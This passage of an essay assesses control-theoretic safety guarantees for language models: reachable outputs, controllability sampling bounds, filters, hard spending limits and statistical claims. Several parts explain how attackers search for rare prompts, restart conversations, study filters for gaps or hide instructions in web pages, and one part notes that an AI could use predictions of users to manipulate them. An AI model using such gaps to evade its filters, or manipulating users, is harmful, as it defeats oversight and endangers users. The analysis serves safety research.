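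These experiments covered only a single next token on models that are now old, but they show that an output that is very unlikely in ordinary use can still be easy to obtain by searching for the right input. The search can miss prompts that work, so the true reachable set may be larger.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for one self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Without any added tokens, part of the layer's output points away from the desired output. If d is the size of that part, the desired output is unreachable with k added tokens whenever

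d > kγ,

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of the token vectors. If d is 11 and γ is 2, no prompt of five tokens can produce the desired output, but a prompt of six might. The bound rules out less as prompts get longer, and chatbots now accept prompts thousands of times longer than the ones tested. It also covers a single layer and not a whole model.

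### Estimating what a dialogue can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026) moves from single tokens to whole dialogues. It treats the user's messages as the control input and measures some property of the model's reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needs no knowledge of how the model works. It estimates the reachable set by holding many conversations and recording which values occur.

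They divide the scale into N bins and draw the user's inputs at random from a fixed distribution. If the number of conversations, m, satisfies

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample includes every bin that those inputs reach with probability p or more. The proof is short. A bin with probability p is missing from all m conversations with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance that any of the N bins is missing is at most N(1 − p)^m. With 10 bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 conversations are enough. With 100 bins, 149 are enough. The theorem assumes only that the scale is bounded and that the conversations are independent. In a test on one model, about 40 conversations would have been enough where the formula required 104.

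To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat this from k different openings and keep only the bins reached from all of them. They count a bin as controllable if at least 90% of openings lead to it. Their second theorem requires

k ≥ ln(εδ) / ln(1 − α),

where α is the 10% of openings that may fail, ε is the tolerated error in the estimated set and δ is here the risk of having drawn too few openings. With ε and the overall risk of a wrong result both at 5%, the two formulas together require about 60 openings with 200 conversations each for a scale of 10 bins.

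The models were rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. In one task, a simulated user asked three small models for a text of a given formality and told them after each attempt whether it was too formal or too informal. With instructions alone, no model covered the whole formality scale within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback did not always help. When the user asked Qwen for 96.31% formality, its first attempt scored 99.72%, and the next three scored between 99.62% and 99.64%.

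Success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma covered the full range of formality but failed to produce both odd and even numbers from enough of the openings. Qwen managed odd and even numbers perfectly but covered only 7% of the range when asked for sentences with a given average word length. Larger models did better, but even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random texts.

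The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably follow such requests better. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees apply only to the prompts, openings and measurements they used. A safe reply usually has to meet several conditions at once, but Amo Alonso and Pavone leave certifying several related properties together to future work.

### Who benefits when a model is hard to steer

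Limited controllability makes a model harder for users to misuse but also harder for designers to keep safe, because neither can fully steer it. Soatto and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a controllable chatbot gives both the attacker and the designer more power.

But poor controllability hinders designers more than attackers. A designer needs safe replies from every opening, which is close to the definition of controllability. An attacker needs only one opening from which a harmful reply is reachable, and can restart until they find it. Suppose a harmful reply is reachable from 5% of openings. That outcome is not controllable by the standard in *GenCtrl*, yet an attacker who tries 59 random openings has a 95% chance of finding one that works.

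Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe, to keep the number of conversations manageable. At their usual settings, the test then needs 72 conversations. If none of them is unsafe, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such conversations are unsafe. That guarantee is far too weak for a public service. Lowering the 5% to 0.1% takes 3,688 conversations.

The paper's example of a safety test specifies too few conversations. It calls for 2,204 conversations, using eight bins, to find toxicity levels that occur with a probability of at least 0.1%. The calculation behind this number mixes base-10 and natural logarithms, and the correct number is 5,073. With 2,204 conversations, the theorem guarantees only 12% confidence instead of 95%.

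The theorem covers only inputs drawn from the tester's distribution. An attacker can instead search for a rare prompt that works, as Bhargava and colleagues did, so a larger sample doesn't extend the guarantee to attackers.

### How risk adds up over turns

Language models usually draw each token at random from a distribution that gives every token a probability above zero. With this sampling, any harmless transcript has some chance, however small, of being followed by a harmful reply, so no set of harmless transcripts is forward invariant with certainty for an unfiltered model. Many services exclude the least likely tokens, and a model can also be set to always pick the most likely one. Both settings make some texts impossible, but not necessarily the harmful ones.

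The remaining guarantee is a bound on the probability of harm. If each turn carries an independent risk of a violation, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one violation in a conversation.

| Chance of a violation per turn | Over 20 turns | Over 100 turns | Over 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

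As with false alarms, violations may all occur in the same few conversations, so a risk of 0.1% per turn can still be only 0.1% over 100 turns. The risk over 100 turns can't exceed 10%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This limit holds only if the 0.1% applies to every turn. A provider that measured the risk on short conversations can't assume that it is the same at turn 90.

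A filter lowers the risk per turn, but seldom to zero. If a model writes a harmful reply in 1% of turns and the filter misses a tenth of them, users still see a harmful reply in 0.1% of turns. If the filter blocks every reply it flags, the set of transcripts without a flagged reply is forward invariant. But this guarantee covers only the replies that the filter flags, so a transcript in the set can still contain harmful replies that it missed.

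### Limits that hold whatever the text says

Stronger guarantees are possible for systems that act through software. Suppose a shopping assistant may spend $50, and the payment program, not the language model, keeps the running total and rejects any purchase that would take the total above $50. The dynamics are then addition, with no error. The disturbance can be any text, including instructions an attacker has hidden on a web page. The fallback is to decline the payment. This setup meets all three requirements, and the states with a total of $50 or less form a forward invariant set.

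Limits on access work the same way. An assistant without permission to open a user's medical file can't copy from it, and one that can read files but not change them can't delete any. These limits hold only if they cover every route to the same result. If the assistant can also pay from a second account, a limit on the first one doesn't cap its spending. Bajcsy and Fisac add that unauthorised people must not be able to remove or alter the safety mechanism.

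A hard limit prevents a specific harm but doesn't help complete the task. ReGuard, the learned filter that Pandya and colleagues tested on shopping carts, kept seven of eight carts within budget by choosing which items to remove. A limit at checkout would have prevented overspending in all eight, but a user whose cart was still too expensive would have received nothing. A provider can use both, with the learned filter to complete the purchase and the hard limit to block overspending if the filter fails.

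Such limits do much less for ordinary conversation, because the user carries out the advice and no program can block a step such as putting a bowl in the microwave. A service can restrict which features children may use. It can also cap the length of a conversation, but users can start another one.

### Claims about stated users and listed attacks

A provider can make a statistical claim about the text of conversations in a stated population. For example, it could state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of conversations of up to 20 turns with its adult users contain a reply that its judge labels harmful. The claim is no longer supported once the provider changes the model or different people start using it. *Conf-Guard* sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which gives a similar guarantee.

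An average over all users can also hide a much higher risk for a few. If 1% of users are especially vulnerable and 10% of their conversations go wrong, those failures add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. A provider that wants to protect these users has to sample and test their conversations separately, which requires knowing who they are. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that even a high-confidence statistical assurance does not rule out extremely rare events with dramatic consequences.

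The other possible guarantee is a worst-case claim over a list of attacks. If the model always picks the most likely token and the filter follows fixed rules, a tester can replay 500 recorded attacks and establish that none gets a harmful reply. This is useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

The number of conversations to check grows quickly if the attacker can react to the replies. With 10 possible messages at each of eight turns, there are 100 million conversations. Adding one more possible message at each turn more than doubles that number. Hu and colleagues tried to extend a check on recorded attacks to every plausible message, but their proof doesn't support that step.

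### The case for the control view

Supporters of the control view can reply that this standard is stricter than the one applied to physical systems. Engineers also certify cars and aircraft using imperfect models. Brakes wear out and roads vary, so engineers add safety margins, state the conditions under which the system may operate, and investigate failures. A conversational filter could be developed in the same way.

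A filter can also be useful without any proof. In the test where an AI advised a simulated driver, ReGuard cut the share of runs that ended in failure by more than half, from 54.7% to 25.4%, though that is still too high to certify a car. Pandya and colleagues could also use one trained filter with several models without access to the models' weights.

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that assurances will improve as AI does, because a more capable model can better predict what people will do and which situations are dangerous. A broader survey, *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), treats language models as dynamical systems and connects changes to prompts, weights and activations as ways of steering a model away from undesired meanings. A shared framework makes it easier to see, for instance, that a monitor is incomplete without a suitable fallback.

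The comparison with physical systems is strongest for accidents. A wet road doesn't change in response to a car's safety certificate, so engineers can measure how roads vary and add a margin that will still be adequate next year. But an attacker can study a filter and look for gaps in what it covers. More capable models help filters predict, but they also help attackers search for those gaps.

Assumptions about people are a weak point even in conventional engineering. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification partly on assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a fault in its flight controls, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. Pilots are trained and follow written procedures, whereas a chatbot's designer has to make assumptions about everyone who might use it, including children and people in distress.

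The control view also carries a risk, because an AI that can predict how people respond over many turns could use those predictions against them. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that someone could use their framework to build manipulative systems. They remain cautiously optimistic, partly because their filter accounts for every plausible reaction without estimating which is most likely, which makes its predictions harder to exploit. That protection weakens when designers train on average outcomes, as Pandya and colleagues did, because a system trained that way performs better if it learns how users are most likely to react.
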